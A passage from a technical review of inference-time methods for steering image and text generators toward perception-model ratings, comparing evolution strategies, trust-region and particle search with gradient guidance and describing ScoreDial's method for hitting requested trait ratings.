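Evolution strategies maintain a probability distribution over noise vectors and shift it towards regions that score well. The best-known is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Its distribution is normal, with a mean m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C that gives the distribution its shape. Each round has four steps:

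1. Draw candidates from the distribution.
2. Score them and keep the better half.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the candidates kept.
4. Widen C along directions in which good candidates lay. Increase σ if recent moves of m point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

The covariance matrix lets the search learn which latent coordinates to change together. For example, if ratings rise only when two coordinates increase by the same amount, CMA-ES can spread its candidates along that diagonal and sample fewer elsewhere.

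For d coordinates, the covariance matrix C has d(d + 1)/2 distinct numbers. StyleGAN2's latent vector has 512 entries, so C has 131,328 numbers, which is manageable. *Paint by Word* (2021) used CMA-ES with StyleGAN2 in this way. The noise for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 entries, so C would have 134 million numbers. For SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of SDXL, the noise has 65,536 entries and C would have 2.1 billion. Schweiger and colleagues rule out full CMA-ES because of its memory use. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a shortage of data is arguably the greater obstacle, since the matrix would fit in about a gigabyte but a few hundred scored pictures can't determine 134 million numbers.

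The separable version, sep-CMA-ES, keeps only the diagonal of C, which is one variance per coordinate. It can widen or narrow the cloud along each axis but can't tilt it, so it no longer learns which coordinates should vary together. 400 pictures give little information for estimating 16,384 variances, so most of the improvement probably comes from moving the mean.

The starting distribution matters. Jajal and colleagues used two related strategies, SNES and PGPE, which estimate from the scores how to change the distribution. When they started from a mean of zero and a variance of one, a few updates took the candidates outside the normal range of lengths, and picture quality fell sharply. Starting from an ordinary random noise vector with a small spread worked better. Schweiger and colleagues list a starting mean of zero and a step size of 0.2 for their sep-CMA-ES. Unless the program rescales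 the candidates, these settings give them a length of about 26 instead of 128, so anyone copying the settings should check the lengths first.

Evolution strategies improved slowly in Jajal and colleagues' tests. After 15 rounds, SNES reached a best ImageReward of 1.39 and PGPE 1.26, no better than best of N. SNES overtook local search only later, but its candidates stayed more varied than CoSyNE's.

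### Trust-region search

Trust-Region Noise Search, or TRS, combines a broad start with several local searches whose step sizes adapt. Schweiger and colleagues' procedure for images is:

1. Spend 20% of the budget on random noise vectors, and make the best 15 the centres of 15 regions.
2. Create candidates around each centre. For each candidate, choose a random share of the entries, between 10% and 90%, and change only those. The region's side length ℓ, initially 0.8, sets the size of the changes.
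3. Render and score the candidates.
4. Multiply a region's ℓ by 1.5 after three improvements in a row, and divide it by 1.5 after three failures in a row.
5. Move the centres to the 15 best noise vectors found so far anywhere, and return to step 2.

Step 5 shifts the budget towards promising regions. This worked better than keeping the regions separate, which is what the Bayesian optimisation method that inspired TRS does.

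Schweiger and colleagues also tested how large perturbations could get before they damaged the picture. Noise became visible at a side length ℓ of about 1.6 when a candidate changed every entry of the noise vector, but pictures stayed coherent up to ℓ = 6.4 when it changed only 5% of them. The likely explanation is that both edits lengthen the vector by similar amounts. Changing a share p of the entries multiplies the squared length by about 1 + pℓ²/12, so the length grows from 128 to 141 in the first case and to 138 in the second.

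The comparison below allowed every method 400 pictures per prompt. Times are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward.

| Method | SD 1.5: ImageReward / HPSv2 | SDXL-Lightning: ImageReward / HPSv2 | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | −0.16 / 0.246 | 0.50 / 0.262 | 2.5 |
| Best of N | 1.44 / 0.302 | 1.54 / 0.324 | 208 |
| Local search | 1.50 / 0.313 | 1.59 / 0.332 | 215 |
| Sep-CMA-ES | 1.56 / 0.319 | 1.67 / 0.344 | 227 |
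| TRS | 1.62 / 0.322 | 1.66 / 0.340 | 227 |

TRS did best on the older generator, and sep-CMA-ES was slightly ahead on the newer one. In designing molecules with requested properties, sep-CMA-ES only matched best of N while TRS did clearly better, so TRS seems the safer choice when there is no time for tuning. Best of N is a sensible first attempt because it has nothing to tune, and it achieved about 90% of TRS's gain in ImageReward and about three-quarters of its gain in HPSv2. Each search maximised the score in its column, so these figures measure how well each method optimises, and people might rank the pictures differently.

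### Resampling during denoising

The methods so far finish every picture before scoring it. Particle methods score pictures partway through and drop the weak ones early. Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, gives a clear account of the usual procedure, sequential Monte Carlo, for a generator of DNA, proteins and small molecules:

1. Start several outputs, the particles, and advance each by one denoising step.
2. Estimate each particle's final score V from the generator's current guess at the finished output.
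3. Give each particle the weight exp(ΔV/α), where ΔV is the change in V since the previous step.
4. Draw a new set of particles with probabilities proportional to these weights. Strong particles get several copies and weak ones tend to disappear.
5. Repeat until the outputs are finished.

With α = 2 rating points, a particle whose predicted rating rises by 3 gets a weight of 4.5, and one whose rating falls by 1 gets 0.6, so the first gets about seven times as many copies on average. The product of the weights along a whole path depends only on the difference between the last score and the first, so with enough particles the method samples from the steered distribution q(x) · exp(r(x)/α).

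The intermediate scores have the same weakness as gradient guidance, because in an image diffusion model they are computed from blurry estimates of the clean image. Kim also notes that the spread of scores changes several-fold during denoising, so a fixed α selects too weakly at some steps and too strongly at others. VGAS corrects this by rescaling the scores at every step. The sampler must also add randomness, since copies of one particle would otherwise all become the same picture.

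Ma and colleagues' search over paths is a simpler related method. It pauses denoising, adds several different noises to each partial picture, denoises a little further and keeps the best. With the same compute on FLUX.1-dev, it reached an ImageReward of 1.49, below the 1.58 of best of N. In Schweiger and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, two particle methods, FK-Steering and DAS, reached 1.48 and 1.51, slightly above best of N, but called the scorer 2,400 times per prompt instead of 400. With a slow or paid scorer, the extra calls could take more time or money than they save on generation.

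### What the search varies

The search methods can work on other things besides the starting noise, and the choice affects whether candidates remain typical of the generator.

| What the search varies | What keeps candidates typical | How they can become atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh starting noises | Each is an ordinary draw | Selection can favour rare outputs |
| Changes to a starting noise | Small steps and rescaling | Length drifts, or patterns build up |
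| A rotation of a starting noise | Length stays exactly the same | Some rotations produce patterned noise |
| Prompt embedding | Nothing, unless the search adds a penalty | The search can reach embeddings that no text produces |
| Prompt text | Each picture is an ordinary output for its prompt | New wording can change much more than the trait |
| Numbers inside the generator | Only a few numbers change | Every later output changes |

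Jajal and colleagues introduced the search over rotations, which keeps one random noise vector and multiplies it by a matrix that rotates it without changing its length. This rules out bad lengths, but a rotation can still turn the vector into any other of the same length, including one whose entries are all equal. In one test, smaller image files scored higher. The best files averaged 18 kB when PGPE searched over rotations, compared with 67 kB for best of N, but many of the pictures were plain or single-coloured and ignored the prompt.

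*PromptEvolver* (2026) uses evolutionary search to find prompts that recreate a given image. Its prompts beat those written by a vision-language model on two quite different generators. The method transfers easily between text-to-image generators because they all accept text, whereas a good noise vector is useful only for the generator it was scored on. But rewording "a woman of 40" to make her look more trustworthy can also change her age, her clothes and the lighting.

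At the other extreme, *Calibri* (2026) uses CMA-ES to tune coefficients that scale the layers of FLUX. CMA-ES was much more efficient than Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, at tuning the same coefficients. The search is done only once, as with fine-tuning, and generating pictures afterward takes no more compute than usual.

### Screening with a cheaper generator

Most of the cost of search goes into rendering candidates that lose. Kim and Lee (2026), in *ProxySearch*, render them first with a distilled generator, a version of the original trained to finish in one to four steps. The "proxy" in the name is this small generator. It makes rough pictures and doesn't rate them, so it does not replace the perception model. The procedure has two stages:

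1. Render 64 starting noises in one step each with the distilled generator, and keep the 8 whose pictures come closest to a target for simple statistics such as brightness and contrast.
2. Render those 8 noises with the full generator, and return the picture with the highest score from a learned scorer.

On FLUX at 50 steps per picture, this search takes 464 denoising steps, compared with 400 for best of 8, and runs 24% longer. Across 553 prompts with two targets each, it reduced the average distance to the target from 0.302 to 0.233 without a detectable loss in the learned score.

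Screening noises with a small generator works only if the full generator ranks them similarly. Kim and Lee rendered 32 noises per prompt with both and compared the rankings. The rank correlation reached 0.80 for statistics of the image, but never exceeded 0.12 for CLIP, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. Keeping the top 8 of 64 noises selects candidates that score about 1.6 standard deviations above average on the small generator. On the full generator, the same candidates would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean if the correlation were 0.80, but only 0.2 if it were 0.12. The correlation for trustworthiness would probably also be low, at least for the parts of the impression that depend on expression and facial shape. Nobody has tested this, but rendering 32 faces with both generators and correlating their predicted ratings would take only minutes.

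Kim and Lee also asked people to compare the method's picture with the best-of-8 picture, using pairs in which the method had moved the statistic in the right direction. People chose the method's picture as the better match for both the prompt and the requested look in 71.7% of 600 judgements. The figure was above 80% for dark, warm and cool looks but 48.1% for bright, high-contrast ones, so people may not notice a measured change even in a simple statistic.

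### Predicting the score before generating

It takes even less computation to predict the score from the prompt and the noise alone and render only the most promising candidate. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, tested this on four generators. For each generator, they rendered 20 noises per prompt for 5,000 prompts, scored the 100,000 pictures and trained small networks to predict the scores. With SDXL on an A100 processor, the two fastest networks ranked 100 new noises in under 0.1 seconds, while rendering a single picture took 6.4 seconds.

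The gains were correspondingly small. The best network raised SDXL's mean PickScore from 21.65 to 21.71. Ma and colleagues rendered about 32 candidates per prompt with a fine-tuned SDXL and chose among them using a combination of scorers that included PickScore. This raised the mean PickScore from 22.54 to 23.54, a gain about 15 times as large, though the prompts and models differed.

Kim and Mills report rank correlations as high as 0.73 between predicted and actual scores, computed across all prompts together. A network can do well on that measure by learning which prompts tend to score high, which doesn't help choose a noise for one prompt. When they trained networks on HPSv2 and compared the chosen pictures with unselected ones for 100 prompts, HPSv2 scored the chosen picture higher for 52 to 58 prompts, not clearly more than chance. ImageReward, used as a check, scored it higher for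 only 39 to 43. On current evidence, rendering ten candidates and scoring them is a better use of time.

### When search is the only choice

A closed generator, available only through a company's interface, provides no derivatives. It usually doesn't accept a noise array either, which rules out searching over noise with local search, genetic algorithms or CMA-ES, even though researchers describe these as black-box methods. The remaining options are best of N and searching over prompt text, with fixed random seeds if the service allows them.

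Some scores, such as file size, object count or the output of a decision tree, have no derivative. If the generator is open, Direct Noise Optimization can still estimate a gradient from several scores. A panel of people can also score candidates, but far fewer than a model can.

A vision-language model that returns a rating as text is the most common case of this kind. Its whole-number answers produce ties, so 5 of 100 faces may share the top rating. The answers may also vary between calls, and a search then tends to pick faces whose ratings happened to come out high. If this random variation is as large as the true spread between candidates, the correlation between a single rating and the model's long-run average is 0.71, and picking the best of 100 gains 2.51 × 0.71, or about 1.8 standard deviations. Rating 25 candidates four times each also takes 100 calls but requires rendering only a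 quarter as many pictures. Averaging the four ratings raises the correlation to 0.89. The expected best of 25 is 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is 1.97 × 0.89, again about 1.8.

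## Gradient steering and search compared

When a generator and a perception model both provide derivatives, either gradient steering or search can raise the predicted rating. Studies comparing the two disagree about which works better, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they held equal.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both methods should use the same generator, control variable and scorer. If one method changes the starting noise and the other changes the prompt embedding, a difference in scores may be due more to the choice of control variable than to the choice between gradients and search. Both methods should also have the same penalty for leaving the generator's usual range, because a method with a penalty will tend to reach a lower score than one without, even if it is the better optimiser.

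Equal work is harder to define, because search and gradient steering do different computations at each step. A genetic algorithm might render 24 pictures per round, while a gradient step renders one picture and backpropagates through it. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a gradient step takes roughly as much as rendering three pictures, or four with gradient checkpointing, which adds another forward pass. Fifteen gradient steps then take as much computation as rendering 45 to 60 pictures, while fifteen rounds of the genetic algorithm render 360. Running time on the same processor is a more practical measure, though it depends partly on memory. A processor that can render 16 pictures at once may have enough memory to backpropagate through only a few.

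Tuning can also decide the result. Both kinds of method depend heavily on a step size, so if a researcher tries ten step sizes for one method and only one for the other, the comparison mostly reflects the unequal tuning. Each method should get the same number of trial settings, on prompts that the final test doesn't use. Search also returns the best of many candidates, so researchers who can do several gradient runs from different starting points should compare search with the best of those runs.

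### Prompt embeddings

*Evolutionary Optimization Trumps Adam Optimization on Embedding Space Exploration* (Pereira Neto, Correia and Machado, 2025) met most of these conditions. It compared sep-CMA-ES with Adam, the usual optimiser for training neural networks, which averages recent gradients and gives each number its own step size. Both methods changed the prompt embedding of SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that can make a picture in one step. sep-CMA-ES ran for 100 rounds of 20 pictures on each of 36 prompts, taking about 15 minutes per prompt. The researchers stopped Adam's runs after the same average time. They scored pictures with the LAION aesthetic predictor, with CLIPScore, which measures how closely CLIP's features for a picture match those for its prompt, or with an equal mix of the two.

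| Goal | Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No steering | 5.75 | 0.278 |
| Aesthetics only | Adam | 7.21 | 0.260 |
| Aesthetics only | sep-CMA-ES | 8.01 | 0.231 |
| Both equally | Adam | 6.13 | 0.308 |
| Both equally | sep-CMA-ES | 7.00 | 0.374 |
| Prompt agreement only | Adam | 5.70 | 0.333 |
| Prompt agreement only | sep-CMA-ES | 5.76 | 0.395 |

These raw scores are safer than the paper's combined "fitness" values, which use the aesthetics-only figure as the baseline in all three settings.

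With aesthetics as the only goal, search reached a higher aesthetic score but lost more prompt agreement, so that result doesn't show which method would give the better picture at the same aesthetic score. The equal mix is stronger evidence for search, because sep-CMA-ES scored higher on both measures and had the higher combined score for all 36 prompts. It also used less memory, 17.6 GB against 39.3 GB.

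The comparison is weakest in its tuning, which the researchers did by hand. Their search began by adding random changes with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each number in the embedding. Adam's learning rate was 0.005, and Adam typically changes each number by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a change of 0.5 takes around 100 steps in the same direction. Adam's final pictures stayed closer to the unsteered ones. Pereira Neto and colleagues attribute this to weaker exploration, but a low learning rate would produce the same pattern. Both methods' scores were still rising when the runs ended, so the size of the gap also depends on the length of the runs. No people rated the pictures, and both scorers rely on CLIP features, so an error in those features could raise the scores from both.

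*3D View Optimization for Improving Image Aesthetics* (2024) found a similar gap in choosing a 3D viewpoint, a problem with far fewer numbers to adjust. Adam barely raised a learned aesthetic score and left the images looking almost the same, while CMA-ES raised the score much more. According to the paper, Adam got stuck in local optima, where every small change lowers the score although a larger one would raise it.

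### Starting noise

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Eliopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the group's evolutionary-search study, compares its methods for optimizing starting noise with Tang and colleagues' Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, two prompt collections (DrawBench and Open Image Preferences) and four scores: ImageReward, HPSv2, prompt agreement measured by CLIP, and JPEG file size.

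In the main test, every optimiser got 15 steps. On DrawBench, the genetic algorithm CoSyNE reached a mean best ImageReward of 1.61 and DNO reached 0.71, while an average unsteered picture scored 0.38. But CoSyNE rendered 360 pictures per prompt and DNO only 15. Even if a gradient step takes as much compute as rendering four pictures, CoSyNE used six times as much as DNO. The CLIP column also has problems, since DNO's score after steering (26.2) is below the unsteered average (32.9), and another method's best pictures score lower than its average ones (28.7 against 32.2). The second result is impossible if both figures use the same scale.

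A second test, on Open Image Preferences, is more informative because the researchers set most methods to take about as long as CoSyNE:

| Method | Mean best ImageReward | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DNO | 1.26 | 1,270 |
| Best of 2,500 | 1.37 | 2,104 |
| Local search | 1.66 | 1,343 |
| SVDD, which keeps the best of several candidates at each denoising step | 1.72 | 1,180 |
| SNES, an evolution strategy | 1.74 | 1,485 |
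| CoSyNE | 1.78 | 1,119 |

The best-of-N score is oddly low, since best of 240 scored 1.49 in the main test on the same collection and a larger N can't lower the expected best. The runtime test may have used only a sample of the prompts, so its rows can be compared with each other but not with the main test. Within the table, search scored clearly higher than DNO in similar time. DNO also used 2.2 to 4.1 times as much memory as the evolutionary methods and ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor when it handled 16 pictures at once.

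Jajal and colleagues concede that gradient methods probably reach higher scores over long runs, and CoSyNE's lead shrank as the number of steps grew. This is plausible because the candidates in a genetic algorithm become more alike over time. In Tang and colleagues' own tests, DNO's aesthetic score was still rising steeply between the third and fifth minutes.

Schweiger and colleagues tested a different gradient method, OC-Flow, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It reached an ImageReward of 0.42 in 335 seconds with 25 GB of memory, while best of 400 reached 1.44 in 208 seconds with 16 GB. But OC-Flow ran for only 15 steps, and it penalises departures from the generator's normal path, so it wasn't maximising ImageReward alone.

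Their molecule test is closer to reaching a requested value. The methods had to bring three predicted chemical properties to given targets by changing 291 numbers. The mean distance from the targets was 1.21 without steering, 0.83 with OC-Flow, 0.47 with best of N and 0.39 with trust-region search. OC-Flow also lowered the share of chemically stable molecules from 88% to 68%, while both search methods kept it at 84% or more. Schweiger and colleagues suspect that the gradients for different properties conflicted. The same might happen when trying to increase trustworthiness while holding attractiveness constant.

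### Diffusion language models

Gradients did better in a study of text by Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked words and fills them in over many steps. At each step, it gives a probability for every possible word at every masked position. The study used the gradient of a learned answer-quality score to adjust these probabilities before the model filled in a word.

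The obstacle is that the scorer expects real words, and a choice between words has no derivative. Their method, EntRGi, gives the scorer a mixture at each position:

input = (1 − w) · average word vector + w · vector of one sampled word

The average weights each word by its probability. The number w runs from 0 to 1 and is highest where the model is least certain. The scorer gets something close to a real word at those positions, because an average over many unrelated words is unlike anything in its training data. Where the model is nearly sure, the average is already close to one word and gives a more accurate gradient.

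The main test used a model with 7 billion parameters and compared the best of four guided answers with the best of four ordinary ones. Guidance scored higher on all three prompt collections. But it took three gradient steps per denoising step and ran at about half the speed, so comparing it with the best of eight ordinary answers would have been fairer. The study doesn't report a best-of-eight score, but we can estimate it. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normally distributed, the gap between the best answer and the average one is 1.38 times as large with eight answers as with four. On RM-Bench, the average ordinary answer scored 2.98 and the best of four scored 5.11, so the best of eight should score about 2.98 + 1.38 × 2.13, or 5.9.

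| Prompt collection | Best of 4 | Guided, best of 4 | Best of 8 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 2.99 | 3.91 | 3.6 |
| JudgeBench | 1.65 | 2.44 | 2.6 |
| RM-Bench | 5.11 | 5.70 | 5.9 |

At equal speed, guidance probably scores higher on one collection and slightly lower on two. A smaller test by Tejaswi and colleagues had similarly mixed results. With one gradient step per denoising step, guidance ran about as fast as best of 4. Its best answer scored 1.77, against 1.89 for best of 4, with one scorer, and 2.64 against 2.49 with a larger one. The average answer improved much more clearly, from 0.69 to 1.04 with the first scorer and from 1.09 to 1.70 with the second. Because guidance improves every output and best of N only picks one, guidance has the advantage when the user needs all four.

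A judge not used in the steering also rated the guided answers slightly higher. Its mean score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 4.15 to 4.25 on RewardBench 2 and by less on the other collections.

### Why the results differ

Best of N chose from four candidates in the text study and from hundreds or thousands in the image studies. It also needs candidates that differ. When Tejaswi and colleagues lowered the model's sampling temperature, which makes its answers less random, the best of four ordinary JudgeBench answers averaged 0.00, barely above the typical answer's −0.07, while guidance reached 1.73.

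High dimensionality should favour gradients over random search, even for images. Suppose the score is linear, with a gradient of size g, in a space of d dimensions. A step of length s along the gradient raises the score by s · g. A random step of the same length changes it by zero on average, with a standard deviation of s · g/√d, so the best of 20 random steps gains about 1.87 · s · g/√d. For Stable Diffusion 1.5's starting noise, √d is 128, so the best of 20 random steps would gain about 1.5% as much as one gradient step.

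Search nevertheless did well on that generator, which suggests that the score is far from linear over the distances between random noise vectors. Two such vectors for Stable Diffusion 1.5 lie about 181 units apart, and the gradient at one poorly predicts the score at the other. A gradient method has to take short steps and can stop at a nearby local maximum, while best-of-N search draws from the whole space.

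Small-scale roughness in the scorer can also mislead gradient steering more than search. In the earlier example, R(u) = 3u + 0.1 · sin(100u), the slope often has the wrong sign. But if a search compares two points half a unit apart, the linear term differs by 1.5, and the sine term can change that difference by at most 0.2. The text study also had a much shorter gradient path, because EntRGi backpropagates only through the scorer and corrects the output at every step, while DNO backpropagates through the whole denoising run.

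*Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem of nearby peaks with a toy generator that has three clusters of outputs. The target steered distribution had 67% of outputs in one cluster. Gradient steps put 38% there, because they tended to move each output towards a cluster close to where it started.

### Methods that combine the two

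The same researchers' own method, ZeNO, put 70% of outputs in that cluster. It uses scores to estimate a direction of travel:

1. Make N slightly changed copies of the current noise vector, each with its own random change ε.
2. Render and score them, and subtract the average score from each.
3. Average the changes, weighting each ε by its score minus the average.
4. Move the noise vector along this average, add a little fresh noise, and rescale the result to its normal length.

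As in DDPO, subtracting the average moves the noise towards changes that scored above average and away from the rest. The copies are a finite distance apart, which also smooths out fine roughness in the scorer. Kim and colleagues designed ZeNO for one-step generators, where extra candidates take little compute, and report results at least as good as those of gradient methods.

A simpler combination uses search to find a promising region, then gradients to make fine adjustments that random changes rarely produce. *Exploring Generative Adversarial Networks for Text-to-Image Generation with Evolution Strategies* (2022) found that a hybrid of CMA-ES and Adam explored the latent space more broadly than Adam alone.

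Particle methods can add gradient guidance between rounds of resampling, but this counts the score twice. Kim's VGAS works this way and does not correct for the double counting. An approximate derivation shows that the two effects multiply. If guidance alone multiplies an output's relative probability by exp(0.2) per point of score, and resampling with α = 2 multiplies it by exp(0.5), together they multiply it by exp(0.7), or about 2.0 instead of the intended 1.6. A user can compensate by choosing a larger α or by correcting the weights for the guidance, as several earlier particle methods do.

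Search can also start from a fine-tuned generator. Jajal and colleagues ran CoSyNE on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on human preferences. The mean best ImageReward rose only from 1.71 to 1.74, so search had already achieved most of the available gain.

### Choosing a method

Most of these comparisons use the score that the methods were optimising, which a method can inflate by exploiting the score's flaws. *MIRA* therefore relies mainly on head-to-head win rates, although these help only if the judge was not used in the steering.

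*Paint by Word* reports a rare comparison judged by people. The researchers trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of birds and used CLIP to match its pictures to 500 written descriptions. They ran either Adam alone or CMA-ES followed by Adam, and three crowd workers compared each pair of pictures. The workers chose the version that began with CMA-ES as the better match for the description 66.2% of the time and as the more realistic picture 75.2% of the time. Yet the researchers had noticed that CMA-ES alone may reach worse scores than Adam, whose pictures looked less like birds the longer it ran. A ranking by score might therefore have favoured the pictures that people liked less. The generator and scorer are old and the study covered only birds, but none of the comparisons of newer models described here used human judges.

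The table below is a starting point based on this evidence. "Full access" means that derivatives are available throughout the generator.

| Access to the generator | Scorer | Budget | Outputs needed | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | Linear in the latent vector | One generation each | Any number | Add a multiple of the weight vector |
| Prompt only | Any | Tens of pictures per output | A few | Best of N, then search over prompt text |
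| Noise or embedding | Returns scores only, or has a jagged gradient | Up to about 100 pictures per output | A few | Best of N |
| Noise or embedding | Returns scores only, or has a jagged gradient | Several hundred pictures per output | A few | Trust-region search or sep-CMA-ES |
| Full access | Smooth gradient | A few times the normal generation time | Many, all different | Guidance at each denoising step |
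| Full access, with memory to spare | Smooth gradient | Several minutes per output | A few | Search, then gradient steps from the best candidate |
| Editable weights | Any; a gradient shortens training | Half a day or more of training | Hundreds with the same change | Fine-tuning |

The results depend heavily on the generator and scorer, so a small pilot is more reliable than any of these rows. For faces, one could run search and gradient steering on the same 20 starting images, with the same running time and number of trial settings for each method, and ask 30 people to rate the 40 results. At Peterson and colleagues' rate of 45 cents per face, the ratings would cost about $18.

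## Reaching a requested rating

The comparisons of gradient steering and search mostly targeted the highest possible score, but many uses need a particular level. A psychologist may want faces that people rate 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1, and a designer may want soap that looks moderately translucent. A method can make faces look more trustworthy by moving each one in the right direction, but to reach 0.7 it also has to move each face by the right amount, which differs from face to face. A requested 0.7 also has to correspond to 0.7 on the raters' scale.

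### Following a request and meeting it

Suppose a steering method responds to a request c with images that people rate H = 0.4 + 0.2c. Requests and ratings correlate perfectly, but a request for 0.9 gives a rating of 0.58, and a request for 0.1 gives 0.42. A correlation or an R² shows only whether ratings follow requests along some line, so checking whether they match requires the error, |H − c|.

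Errors also need a baseline. For requests of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a method that ignores the request and always produces images rated 0.5 has a mean error of 0.24. A mean error of 0.2 on this scale is therefore only slightly better than no control.

One generator can be better than another at moving ratings in the requested direction but worse at reaching the requested value. In *EmoFeedback²* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), 20 people rated pictures from 1 to 9 for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how excited or calm it is), without knowing the requested values. When the requested valence changed, their ratings moved the right way in 71% of neighbouring pairs of pictures from *EmotiCrafter* (2025), a generator trained to take valence and arousal as numbers, and in 61% of pairs from Qwen-Image, a general text-to-image model. Yet EmotiCrafter missed the requested valence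 by 1.02 points on average, compared with 0.93 for Qwen-Image.

### Conditioning and feedback

A method can aim for a requested value c in two basic ways. Conditioning trains the generator on labelled examples to take the value as an input. The user then passes in c, and nothing checks whether the output matches it. Feedback uses the perception model to score the current output, then corrects the difference from c. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control, respectively.

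Conditioning needs examples along the whole scale, but rated images tend to cluster in parts of it. *Efficient Covariance-Aware Vicinal Latent Diffusion for Continuous Conditional Image Generation* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names sparse and unbalanced labels as a cause of visual artefacts and of outputs that don't match the requested value. For *MooD*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 63,387 images with valence and arousal labels. About 61% were pleasant and exciting, but only 6% were pleasant and calm. The researchers warn that their method may work less well where examples are scarce.

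Feedback can act while the generator is being trained as well as when it makes a picture, and EmoFeedback² uses both. In training, reinforcement learning rewards pictures whose predicted valence and arousal are close to the request. At generation time, the system makes eight pictures, and a vision-language model compares the closest with the furthest and rewrites the prompt for the next round. Shu and colleagues measured each part with a predictor that had supplied none of the feedback:

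| Feedback | Valence error (1–9 scale) | Arousal error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Prompt revision only | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Training reward only | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The training reward helped slightly more and adds no time per picture, whereas each extra round of prompt revision takes about 20 seconds. The advantage of prompt revision is that it does not change the generator's weights.

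### ScoreDial's regressors and conditioning

*ScoreDial*, from November 2026, combines conditioning with feedback inside a single sampling run. It covers four traits:

| Trait | Rated images | Original scale | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| How slip-resistant a tyre tread looks | 118 | 1–5 | 0.697 |
| Visual complexity of a room | 100 | 0–100, from pairwise choices | 0.613 |
| Desire to eat a food | 479 | 0–100 | 0.705 |
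| Translucency of a bar of soap | 150 | 1–7 | 0.909 |

Each perception model is a ridge regression on features from a frozen image-recognition network. The figure for soap may be too high, because photographs of the same bar could appear in both the training and test sets.

The researchers put all four scales on a range from 0 to 1. For tyres and food, 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest mean ratings in the dataset. A request for 0.9 therefore means a rating near the top of the rated examples, which may be well below the top of the raters' scale.

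To condition the generator, the perception model R first labels every image in a training pool of 100 to 984 images. The generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, then learns to produce images of that kind given R's label. A small network turns the label into a vector, and the generator adds this vector to the signal that carries the noise level and the prompt to each of its blocks. Few tyres had extreme scores, so the researchers added flipped copies of the 150 lowest- and highest-scoring treads. This stage uses no new human ratings, which keeps its cost low but means the generator also learns R's mistakes.

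### One correction, step by step

Sampling takes 30 denoising steps. The first fifth of them use conditioning alone. After that, each step includes a correction:

1. Compute the clean estimate in the compressed space and decode it into a picture.
2. Score the picture with R and subtract c.
3. Compute the gradient of the squared error with respect to the clean estimate, and rescale this gradient to a length of 1.
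4. Move the clean estimate against the gradient by a fraction s of the estimate's own length.

The fraction is

s = λ · |R(x) − c| · w(σ), with w(σ) = 0.2 + 0.8σ

Here σ is the noise level, which falls from 1 to 0, and λ is 0.4 until the last fifth of the steps, when it drops to 0.05. Suppose R gives the current estimate 0.62, the request is 0.90 and σ is 0.5. Then w = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and

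s = 0.4 × 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.067

so the clean estimate shifts by 6.7% of its length, in the direction that raises R. If the error were only 0.05 at the same noise level, the shift would be 1.2%.

As in MPGD, no gradient passes through the denoiser. Each guided step runs twice, with some noise added back in between, a technique from Universal Guidance. One picture takes 29.5 seconds on an RTX 5090, versus 5.5 seconds without guidance.

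Both the error factor and the rescaling matter. Without the error factor, |R(x) − c|, the shift in the example would be 24% of the estimate's length however close the picture already was to the requested rating. Removing the factor raised the mean error from about 0.01 to between 0.07 and 0.08. When the researchers used the raw gradient without rescaling, the error was 0.18 to 0.21, about the same as with conditioning alone, probably because the gradient was too small to correct much.

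### Agreement without movement

To check whether the traits had changed along with R's scores, the researchers fitted an auditor for each trait, using the same human ratings but features from a different network, SigLIP. They measured how much the auditor's score rose when the requested rating went from 0.1 to 0.9 with the same starting noise.

Each cell in the table gives the mean error according to R, followed by the rise in the auditor's score. MPGD-flow and UG-flow are flow-model versions of MPGD and Universal Guidance.

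| Method | Tyres | Rooms | Food | Soap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value written in the prompt | 0.267 / −0.014 | 0.391 / 0.001 | 0.260 / −0.017 | 0.260 / 0.027 |
| MPGD-flow | 0.003 / −0.021 | 0.024 / 0.055 | 0.015 / 0.124 | 0.013 / 0.078 |
| MPGD-flow, stronger | 0.128 / 0.053 | 0.130 / 0.157 | 0.083 / 0.134 | 0.070 / 0.152 |
| UG-flow | 0.179 / 0.096 | 0.179 / 0.185 | 0.187 / 0.076 | 0.182 / 0.312 |
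| ScoreDial, feedback only | 0.015 / 0.041 | 0.008 / 0.160 | 0.008 / 0.090 | 0.009 / 0.114 |
| ScoreDial, conditioning only | 0.196 / 0.184 | 0.201 / 0.295 | 0.241 / 0.079 | 0.159 / 0.465 |
| ScoreDial, both | 0.013 / 0.285 | 0.007 / 0.410 | 0.009 / 0.187 | 0.007 / 0.452 |

On tyres, MPGD-flow came closer to the requested values than any other method, with a mean error of 0.003, but the auditor's score didn't rise. Anyone who checked only R would therefore have chosen a method with no measurable effect on the trait. Making MPGD-flow stronger raised the auditor's score more, but still less than ScoreDial did, and the method then missed the requested values.

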